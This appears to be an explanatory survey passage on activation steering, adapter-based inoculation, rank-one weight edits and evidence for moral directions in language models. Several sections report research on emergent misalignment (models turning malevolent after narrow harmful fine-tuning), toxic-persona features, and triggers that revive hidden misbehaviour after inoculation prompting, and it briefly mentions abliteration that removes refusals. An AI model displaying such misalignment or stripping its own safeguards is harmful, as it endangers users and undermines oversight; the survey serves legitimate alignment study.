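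The training data are ordinary instructions and answers, which need no labels and needn't have anything to do with the concept. Each one goes into three prompts: a neutral prompt $x$, a prompt $x^+$ that asks for the concept, and a prompt $x^-$ that asks for its opposite. The original model $M$ processes all three. At each chosen layer $\ell$, this gives a target

$$t_\ell = R_\ell(M, x) + \alpha\,\big[R_\ell(M, x^+) - R_\ell(M, x^-)\big] + \beta\, r_\ell$$

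where $R_\ell$ stands for the activations at that layer, $r_\ell$ is an optional fixed vector for the concept, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strengths. The adapted model $M'$ processes only the neutral prompt, and gradient descent adjusts the adapters to minimise

$$L = \sum_\ell \big\lVert m\,\big(R_\ell(M', x) - t_\ell\big) \big\rVert_2$$

The mask $m$ is 0 for tokens before the answer and 1 for tokens in it, so only the answer's activations count.

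Suppose a token's activation is $(3, 4)$ under the neutral prompt, $(3.4, 4.3)$ under an honesty prompt and $(2.6, 3.7)$ under a dishonesty prompt. The contrast between the last two is $(0.8, 0.6)$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, the target is $(4.6, 5.2)$, the same point reached by adding $2u$ in the first section's steering example. An adapter usually starts with no effect, so the loss for this token begins at 2, the distance from the neutral activation to the target, and falls as training adjusts the adapter's weights to produce the shift. Afterwards the researcher can merge $BA$ into $W$, and the model runs at its original speed.

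On TruthfulQA, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% with LoRRA, compared with 42.4% with the fixed vector and 54.0% with a new vector for each question. The adapter seems to have learned part of how the right steering varies between questions. Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to change how immorally agents behave in text-based games.

The loss depends only on activations, so the adapter also learns any unintended difference between the two prompts, such as in formality or caution.

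### Why adding an unwanted trait can reduce it

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often teaches a model more than its developers intended. When researchers fine-tuned models on bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine, the models began giving malevolent answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to stop this by adding a vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

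This sounds backwards, but the log-odds picture of steering explains it. Suppose a model shows some trait 0.2% of the time, which is a log-odds of −6, and the training data show it 90% of the time, a log-odds of 2.2. If $s$ is the push from the vector and $\delta$ is the change that the weights learn, training continues until

$$-6 + \delta + s = 2.2$$

Once the researcher takes the vector away, only $\delta$ is left:

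| Push during training, $s$ | Change in the weights, $\delta$ | Trait without the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 90% |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| 8.2 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | −1.8 | 0.04% |

With a push of 8.2, the steered model already fits the data, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. With a push of 10, training changes the weights to counteract the push, and the model ends up showing the trait less than it did at the start. Real training works by the same mechanism, though it doesn't follow a single equation this neatly.

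This effect also works against a researcher who wants to make a model more moral. If the researcher adds a morality vector while fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, the vector will produce some of that behaviour and the weights will learn less of it. By this logic, the researcher would add an immorality vector during fine-tuning instead.

### Supplying a trait or blocking it

A more obvious approach is to block the unwanted trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the part of each activation that lies in a subspace for the trait:

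$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The removal applies both when the model computes its output and when gradient descent computes the weight updates, so the model learns without using those directions. The removal stops when training ends.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches across nine setups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each setup, the training data showed one trait that the model should learn and another that it shouldn't. In one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the aim was for it to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Measuring both traits is fairer than measuring only the unwanted one, because a method that stops a model from learning at all would look perfect if only the unwanted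 trait were measured.

To build the vector for preventative steering, Riché and colleagues used five pairs of system prompts and 50 questions meant to bring out the unwanted trait, all written by a language model. In each pair, one prompt asked for the trait and the other for its opposite. They sampled ten answers per question under each prompt, kept pairs of coherent answers that clearly differed in the trait, and took the difference in mean activations at a single layer. They added this vector at every token during training. They tried coefficients of 1 and 5, and 5 worked better.

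For CAFT, Riché and colleagues first trained an adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They generated answers to 512 prompts with the adapter attached and recorded how it changed the activations at three layers. PCA on these changes gave five candidate directions per layer. A language model then described the texts that most activated each direction and rated the direction's relevance to the trait from 0 to 100. Directions rated at least 70 went into $Q$. The original CAFT compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the task itself. Riché and colleagues changed this because that comparison would mix the wanted trait with the unwanted one.

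They also tested their own method, the inoculation adapter, which follows the same logic as preventative steering but supplies the trait through an adapter instead of a vector. They trained one adapter on the unwanted trait, froze it, and left it attached while they trained a second adapter on the task. Then they removed the first adapter.

Supplying the unwanted trait during training worked better than blocking it. Among the older methods, preventative steering had one of the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, and CAFT did not. The basic inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than preventative steering did. A version that learns how strongly to apply the frozen adapter at each token kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more.

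These rankings are tentative because results varied a lot between setups and the confidence intervals on the averages are wide. The comparison also somewhat favored preventative steering, since Riché and colleagues reported the best of three vectors in the four setups with emergent misalignment.

Three of the setups involved traits that a prompt couldn't reliably bring out: a letter-shifting cipher that the model didn't know, hate speech that it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed prompts poorly. Preventative steering worked for the cipher and the hate speech. For sycophancy, only the inoculation adapters had an effect, and it was partial. Morality vectors usually come from contrasting prompts or texts too, so a vector for a trait that the model can't yet display may be poor.

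Two control experiments support the explanation that the model doesn't learn the trait because the adapter already supplies it. A frozen adapter with random weights, scaled to the same size, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. A frozen adapter for the wrong trait, such as writing in capitals, helped in several setups, but much less than the right one. However, the small benefit from the wrong adapter suggests that the model may have learned to show the unwanted trait only when the adapter is present, rather than not learning it at all.

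### Reserving a direction from the start

All these methods depend on first finding the concept in a trained model. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead choose the direction before training and draw the concept towards it. Concept whitening also gave concepts their own axes, but it needed a set of example images for each concept, whereas Sparse Concept Anchoring uses labels for fewer than one in a thousand training examples.

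The network in their experiments is an autoencoder for colours. It takes in the red, green and blue values of a colour, compresses them into an activation of four or five numbers, and tries to rebuild the colour. The network rescales every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. Writing $\hat z$ for the rescaled activation, the training loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100} + \lambda_c\, \ell\,(1 - \hat z \cdot v_c)$$

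The first term is the ordinary error between the original colour $x$ and the rebuilt one $\hat y$. The middle term keeps the $B$ colours in a training batch apart. Because of the exponent of 100, it affects only near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but one with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001. The last term anchors red to the chosen direction $v_c$, here the first axis. The label $\ell$ is 1 for a colour that someone has marked as red and 0 for everything else, so this term pulls only marked colours towards $v_c$.

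For concepts that need more than one dimension, Fraser and Wielopolski penalise any component of a labelled activation that lies outside a chosen subspace. They placed vivid colours in a plane this way, and the hues formed a colour wheel. They can also reverse the penalty to repel activations. Applying this to all colours clears other content out of the direction reserved for red.

About 83 of the 96,064 training samples carried a red label, or 0.09%. The labels were also noisy, since even pure red received one only 8% of the time. Fraser and Wielopolski then tested two ways of getting rid of red. Suppression subtracts the activation's component along the red direction while the network runs. Deletion sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from red's axis. The increases in error were:

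| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Deletion, attraction only | Suppression, with repulsion | Deletion, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing pure red with middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give an average error of 0.33, so very little of red survived.

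The cyan result is the most instructive for morality. Cyan is the opposite of red, and without repulsion the network apparently put it at the other end of red's axis, so deleting the axis destroyed both colours. A network might well put kindness and cruelty at opposite ends of one axis too, in which case deleting that axis to remove cruelty would also remove kindness.

The table shows the most selective network from 60 training runs of each design. Across all the runs, Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect). This averaged 0.95 for suppression and hardly varied, but averaged 0.86 for deletion, with a standard deviation of 0.15. No fixed weights for the loss terms worked well, so they also had to schedule changes to the weights during training, adjusting the schedule by hand as they watched the activations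 move. This is easy with a network that trains for 1,500 steps, but would take a lot of time and computation with a language model.

The small share of labels is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only 512 colours. Each one came up about 188 times, and pure red should have received a label about 15 times. A language model, by contrast, trains on most of its text only once or a few times. Even 0.09% of ten trillion tokens is nine billion, far more than people could label by hand. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages automatically, or by their source, and applying a weak pull to every token in them.

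People agree on which colours are red, but what a morality direction means would depend on how the training text is labelled. Labelling passages about ethics would anchor moral content, while labelling passages that describe good conduct would anchor rightness. Labelling passages by source could also anchor the style of philosophy journals or religious texts. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that labels for language are subjective and that similarity depends on context. They leave open which layers to anchor a concept at, and they propose a language model the size of GPT-2 as a next step. Their tests all weaken or remove red, so the results don't show that pushing *towards* an anchored direction would amplify the concept cleanly.

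### Writing a direction into finished weights

A constant push is easy to make permanent: a researcher can add the steering vector to a layer's bias, the fixed list of numbers that some layers add to their output. Changing the layer's weight matrix allows more, because the push can then depend on the input. The simplest such change is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers $u$ times a row of numbers $v^\top$:

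$$(W + u v^\top)\,a = Wa + (v \cdot a)\,u$$

Here $a$ is the list of numbers that the matrix multiplies. The layer computes what it did before and then adds $u$ multiplied by the dot product $v \cdot a$. The change is therefore always along $u$, and $v$ determines which inputs produce it.

Rank-One Safety Injection, which Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues introduced in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), uses such a change to make models refuse more harmful requests. It finds the direction $u$ by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, then adds a rank-one matrix to every matrix that writes into the residual stream, without fine-tuning. Refusals of harmful requests rose, as judged by a separate safety model, while scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The method also restored refusals in models that other people had deliberately "uncensored".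 It is roughly the reverse of abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of a model's weights.

Refusal is a convenient target because a model either refuses or it doesn't, but it is also a narrow one. A model with a stronger refusal direction won't necessarily give better advice about a sick parent or a dishonest colleague.

The best-known rank-one edit is the one GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that the edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. They described this as editing weights "natively". Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra had made the edit by writing Python programs, not just by looking at the raw weights.

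Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the edit step by step. Before the edit, Qwen looped until it reached its length limit on 93% of the MATH-500 problems. The loop direction $u$ is the difference in means from just four of Astra's pairs of synthetic texts, scaled to length 1.

Astra then edited the last matrix of the multilayer perceptron in layers 15 and 19. The columns $w_j$ of this matrix are the vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream. The edit changes how far each one points along $u$:

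$$w_j' = w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the neuron no longer adds anything along the loop direction. With $\alpha = 6$, a neuron that used to add 1 unit of looping adds −5 instead. Barry lists how Astra's attempts did on batches of practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
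| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

Each edited column changes by a multiple of $u$, so the edit to a layer is a rank-one matrix with $v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)$. The edit therefore adds −6 times the edited neurons' original contribution along the loop direction. As Wang and colleagues point out, the steering strength depends linearly on the current activations. They improved on the edit by training $v$, which they call a sensing vector, while keeping the same $u$.

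Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a standard optimisation method. It looks for a $v$ that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ and hardly affects productive ones. With Astra's direction, it changed only an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

The edit probably removed an obstacle and added little or no mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a rerun in which the unedited Qwen model scored 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode off, which is the default setting. On a small Gemma model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Similarly, an edit along a morality direction could presumably bring out moral considerations that a model already represents and omits from its answers, but could not supply ones it has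 never learned.

With a negative $\alpha$, the same formula amplifies a concept. At $\alpha = -1$, every edited neuron adds twice as much along $u$ as before. If $u$ were a rightness direction, the edit would exaggerate the judgements those neurons already contribute, much like the sign-dependent operation described earlier. It would be much harder to test than the edit that fixes loops, because maths problems have correct answers and anyone can see when a model is repeating itself.

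Researchers can also look for a direction in a model's weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. This cancels out the changes the two copies share. Adding the resulting direction to a model's weights, or subtracting it from them, changed sycophancy and could also make a model misaligned. As with a difference in means, the direction also reflects any other systematic difference between the two sets of training examples.

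### Will gradient descent rebuild a blocked concept?

Gradient descent makes any change that lowers the loss, so if a researcher blocks one direction for a concept that the training data reward, the network may learn to represent the concept in another way. Suppose two directions can each raise the log-odds of a trait, and fitting the data requires a total change of 8.2, as in the earlier example. If the researcher blocks one direction, training can produce the full 8.2 through the other, and the model still shows the trait 90% of the time. Blocking works only if the blocked subspace covers every route that training could easily find. Fraser and Wielopolski mention earlier work in which networks routed around removed parts, an effect called "compensatory masquerade".

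CAFT's weak average results are what we would expect if this objection were right, but they don't prove it. The blocked directions came from at most five components at each of three layers, so they may have missed much of the trait from the start. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether new directions for the trait appeared during training.

Preventative steering largely avoids the problem because it leaves the routes open but removes the reason to use them. It even depends on the network's ability to compensate. With a push of 10 in the earlier table, the weights learned to offset it. The objection is therefore strong against blocking a concept that the data reward, but much weaker against supplying it.

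A model can, however, learn the trait and tie it to a trigger. This happens with inoculation prompting, where researchers instruct the model to misbehave during training and drop the instruction afterwards. The models then appear to behave well under ordinary prompts. But Riché and colleagues found that prompts resembling the training instruction could bring the misbehaviour back, even ones with the opposite meaning, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant."

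With an inoculation adapter, the natural trigger is the adapter itself, which a prompt cannot reattach. Across three setups, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers after training with the basic version. Versions that adjust the adapter's strength left some triggers, but weaker ones than prompting did. In two setups, they also had another AI system search for harmful behaviour in 20 conversations with each model, then pooled the worst prompts from all the models. These prompts made the models trained with a basic inoculation adapter no more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence because a search can always miss a trigger.

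Models trained with each of these methods still showed the trait when directly prompted to. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning itself undoes some of a model's training to refuse.

The colour experiments are a poor test of the objection because the networks had almost no room for a second copy of red. A colour has three numbers, and a four-number activation of length 1 also has only three that can vary freely. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so clearing one would leave plenty of room for the concept to reappear. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that a deleted concept may leave traces in the rest of the network that could help someone recover it.

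Rank-one edits involve no gradient descent, so the model cannot rebuild the concept during the edit, but later fine-tuning could still undo the change. If training on the new data favors an answer that the edit makes less likely, the weights can learn to cancel the edit's effect, as in preventative steering. Someone fine-tuning a model for another purpose might likewise weaken a morality direction written into its weights without noticing.

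## Do language models have a direction for morality?

Every method of amplifying a concept starts from a direction. Researchers have been looking for a moral direction since at least 2021. The evidence now points to several that partly overlap, but it is less clear that morality is what they have in common.

### The moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, were the first to report a "moral direction" in a transformer. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and used a version of BERT to turn each question into a single vector. They then found the direction by running PCA on these vectors. An action's moral score is the projection of its vector onto that direction, scaled so that "killing people" scores −1.

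This is a direction for rightness, because it separates things people should do from things they shouldn't. It explained 25.64% of the variance in the vectors, which Schramowski and colleagues incorrectly call the majority.

They also put the questions to 29 students and 234 people online. BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online participants' answers. The scores depended partly on context. "Killing time" scored 0.4, and "helping" scored 0.5 but "helping a thief" scored −0.2. In a separate test with 966 pairs of statements, many differing by only a few words, the direction identified the more acceptable one 84% of the time.

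However, Schramowski and colleagues used the results of earlier work to choose positive, neutral and negative verbs. When they drew verbs at random instead, the first component explained only 14.73% of the variance on average, and its correlation with human ratings ranged from none to moderate. Including very good and very bad actions in the list therefore largely determines what PCA will find.

Very good and very bad actions also differ in how pleasant and how dangerous they are, and some of BERT's mistakes seem to come from treating danger as wrongness. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, but the online participants gave it 0.8. "Having a gun to defend myself" scored −0.7, but the online participants were evenly split.

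Schramowski and colleagues then used the direction to make GPT-2, an early text generator, less toxic. At each step, their code added each likely next word to the text so far and scored the result with BERT. It dropped words that lowered the score below a threshold but always kept at least five. They generated ten continuations for each of 100,000 prompts. With the threshold at zero, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31% for prompts that were already toxic, and from 29% to 7% for other prompts.

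The experiment filtered GPT-2's output with a direction from BERT. It didn't steer GPT-2, because GPT-2's activations never changed. The experiment shows that the direction is good at detecting abusive text, but it can't show whether either model uses such a direction to judge actions.

### Six foundations, six directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied moral content rather than rightness. He asked whether a model has one direction for text that raises a moral matter or a separate direction for each moral foundation.

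The main experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a base model with 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. Another language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each of the six foundations. Each pair matched a sentence about the foundation, such as one about loyalty or betrayal, with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation at each layer, using 32 of the pairs, and took the probe's weights as the foundation's direction.

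Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The angles between the six directions are more informative. Their cosines would be close to 1 if the model represented only that a text was moral, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated.

The average cosine between the moral directions was 0.26. In a middle layer, the cosines ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Reblitz-Richardson then built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common that this assortment of non-moral directions does not.

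This comparison works only because every sentence had its own neutral partner. Suppose six unrelated concepts have average activations $c_1, \dots, c_6$ and the neutral texts have the average $n$. Let all seven vectors have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. Subtracting the same $n$ from every concept gives

$$\cos(c_i - n,\; c_j - n) = \frac{n \cdot n}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six unrelated, non-moral concepts with the same set of 40 neutral statements. The resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.53, twice the figure for moral concepts. They overlap because they all point away from the same neutral texts.

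An overlap of 0.26 has consequences for steering. If every pair of foundations had exactly this cosine, a push of length 1 would change the readings as follows:

| Push along | Care | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| The care direction | 1 | 0.26 |
| The average of all six | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Care with that average removed | 0.79 | −0.16 |

The average direction is the closest thing here to a general morality vector, but it moves each foundation only about three-fifths as far as that foundation's own direction does. Removing the average from the care direction doesn't isolate care, because the resulting direction slightly lowers the other five foundations.

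The overlap is probably larger for the vectors people steer with. A difference in means usually steers better than a probe, and in the earliest layer, differences in means had an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes. A "care" vector computed as a difference in means would therefore include more of the other foundations.

### How solid are the foundation directions?

Psychologists who work with Moral Foundations Theory usually divide the foundations into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. The directions did not fall into these groups at any layer. Care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, appeared in the same cluster more often than any other pair, at 10 of the 16 layers.

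This is weak evidence against the psychological grouping. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the test's lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reblitz-Richardson therefore reports no evidence for the grouping but does not claim to have ruled it out.

The common part appeared early in the model's training. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000, and then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to have first learned a general representation of moral content and then slowly separated the foundations.

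A bigger doubt is that the common part might be emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal or cruelty are more emotional than their neutral partners. Only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, is emotional, so they can't show whether six emotional directions would overlap. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, but did not run it.

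The samples were also small. Each probe had 2,048 weights fitted to 64 sentences, and its direction was reasonably stable under resampling only from layer 6 onwards. An attempted replication used 30 short scenarios from a published set that people had sorted by foundation. In OLMo-2 7B, the six new directions had average pairwise cosines of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. But they were differences in means from a shared neutral baseline, which, as shown above, produces cosines around 0.5 even for unrelated concepts.

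The two sets of texts gave different directions for the same foundation, with a cosine of only 0.19 for care and 0.07 for authority. Some of this mismatch must be noise, since the new directions used five scenarios each. Even so, a "care direction" seems to depend heavily on whose sentences about care were used to build it.

The geometry was similar in the 7B model and in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has a different architecture, but all three models come from one developer and were trained on similar text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) study the foundations in 14 models from four families. The geometry may also depend on language. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) reports that models represent moral content in English and Chinese in related but different subspaces, and encode concepts such as loyalty and authority differently in the two languages.

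### Is a dilemma the sum of its parts?

Many moral questions set one foundation against another. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson used 20 such dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, and trained a separate probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from matched neutral texts.

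If a model builds a dilemma out of its two foundations, the dilemma's direction should lie in the plane that contains theirs. Reblitz-Richardson measured this as

$$S = \big\lVert \text{proj}_{A,B}(d) \big\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the dilemma's direction, scaled to length 1, and the projection is onto the plane of foundations $A$ and $B$. A score of 1 means that the dilemma lies entirely in the plane.

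The average was 0.118 at each dilemma's best layer, compared with 0.044 for the planes of foundations that were *not* in the dilemma, so the choice of foundations matters. The dilemma's two foundations contributed about equally. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions (average cosine 0.273) than those that didn't (0.196).

That leaves 88% of the dilemma direction unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the moral conflict itself. A more mundane explanation is that the dilemmas are short stories, while the foundation sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson's results lend this some support, because the dilemma directions stopped clustering apart from the foundation directions once everything outside the moral subspace was removed. Testing stories about non-moral conflicts, such as speed versus cost, would help distinguish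 the two explanations.

When the texts changed from statements to stories, the foundation directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs. But the cut-off that had separated moral from neutral statements worked barely better than chance on stories about authority and loyalty, because the neutral point had moved. This is a problem for the sign-dependent operation described earlier, which needs zero to be neutral.

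### Probes for five ethical theories

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on the five parts of ETHICS, a set of moral test questions. The parts are deontology (ethics based on rules and duties), utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They used six models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Despite these names, the probes didn't detect which theory a model was applying. The justice questions ask whether a scenario is just, the utilitarian questions ask which of two scenarios is preferable, and the deontology questions ask whether a given excuse or scenario should occur. All three sets concern rightness, but their formats differ. The virtue questions ask whether some behaviour shows a particular trait, so "yes" can be the correct answer even when the behaviour is cruel.

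Xu and colleagues trained each probe on one part and tested it on the other four. They argue that if the models had a single good–bad axis, a probe should transfer equally well to every part. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a deontology probe was right 67% of the time on virtue questions, but a commonsense probe was right 51% of the time on justice questions, about chance. The pattern varied by model family. Virtue was isolated in both Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model the commonsense probe failed on the other four parts.

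The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the frameworks share features, but a linear probe assigns high confidence to any activation far from its decision boundary, regardless of why the activation is there.

Their most interesting result concerns disagreement. They scored the conflict between the deontology and utilitarian probes as

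$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u)$$

where $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probes' probabilities and each confidence $c$ is $2|p - 0.5|$. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.1, both confidences are 0.8 and the conflict is 0.64. If one probe gives 0.5, the conflict is 0. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each question. Models gave less consistent answers to questions with more conflict, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. But hard questions could cause both the conflict and the inconsistency, and Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty.

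Two follow-up checks undermined much of the rest. The probes' predictions correlated only weakly between the original questions and rewordings with the same meaning. Steering along the probes' directions changed how often the models chose answer A over answer B but didn't make them more accurate. The probes had apparently learned something about wording and answer letters.

Xu and colleagues maintain that the uneven transfer still rules out a single axis. That conclusion seems too strong. Each part of ETHICS has its own template, so probes that rely on wording would transfer badly even if the model had a single moral axis.

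*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026) has better evidence because it tests how the directions affect the model. Across 13 models and six moral systems, it reports a small "endorsement subspace" in which each system has its own direction. Endorsement is a form of rightness, since it concerns whether the model approves. The directions are geometrically distinct, but one can often replace another when researchers intervene on the model, though some replacements work better than others.

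Two directions can be distinct and still have the same effect when used for steering. For example, one system's direction might be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and another's $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Their cosine is 0.36, so they are easy to tell apart. But if later layers use only the first number to reach a verdict, an equal push along either direction has the same effect on the verdict.

The subspace already exists in base models, and it changes mainly during fine-tuning on example answers, not during later training on people's preferences. Vectors for ethical theories also share a component, but *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) finds that this component aligns with a generic request to apply some ethical framework.

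### Is there a direction for behaving badly?

A model can recognise that theft is wrong and still recommend it, so directions for good or bad conduct need separate evidence. Much of that evidence comes from further work on emergent misalignment, which can result from training on insecure code or bad advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that most affected misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

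The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The rise in this feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

This "toxic persona" direction represents a kind of speaker, not a moral topic, a verdict or an ethical theory, so it doesn't fit any of the three meanings of a morality direction. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and they had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a feature for satire did cause factual errors. The ten directions were more similar to each other than random features are, but they were not the same.

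Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar mixture of features in four open-weight models, including some for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

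Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued for a more general direction in 2025. They calculated it as the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on bad answers and on good ones. Removing this direction from other misaligned models made them behave better too, and directions from different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with more varied training data. The average cosines were:

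| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction for odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, was closer to the direction for bad medical advice than the direction for the same advice in code form was. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the format of the conversation. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

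Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. The further a prompt's activation lay from the average of the training prompts, the less evil the model's answer was after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for the theory, because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the best layer for each model.

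Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, controlled for format in a different way. Nadaf gave the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so only the description of the speaker could change the model's activations on it. Nadaf did this in four domains and found a four-dimensional subspace for each. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

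Code shared this subspace as fully as the other domains did, which may explain the conflict with Li and colleagues. A model can represent a reckless speaker in much the same way across formats, but a direction computed from the model's good and bad answers also reflects the format of the training data.

Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace did nothing. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have reduced misalignment only by blocking most of the learning. The evidence comes from one model, and the contrast was between recklessness and caution, though an adviser can be reckless without being immoral.

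Misaligned models don't always have a consistent bad character either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. This mismatch between self-description and behaviour is similar to the one Kocielnik and colleagues found with their risk-taking vectors.

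### One axis, several, or several with a common part?

These results are hard to reconcile with a single moral axis. The six foundation directions are about 75° apart, but if there were only one axis, they would point in almost the same direction. The features behind misaligned behaviour would also be interchangeable, whereas some lead to illegal recommendations and others to false statements.

The best of the three readings is that models have several directions for morality that share a common part. Entirely separate directions would not explain why the directions for the moral foundations overlap twenty times as much as those for non-moral concepts, or why the directions for different moral systems can partly replace each other.

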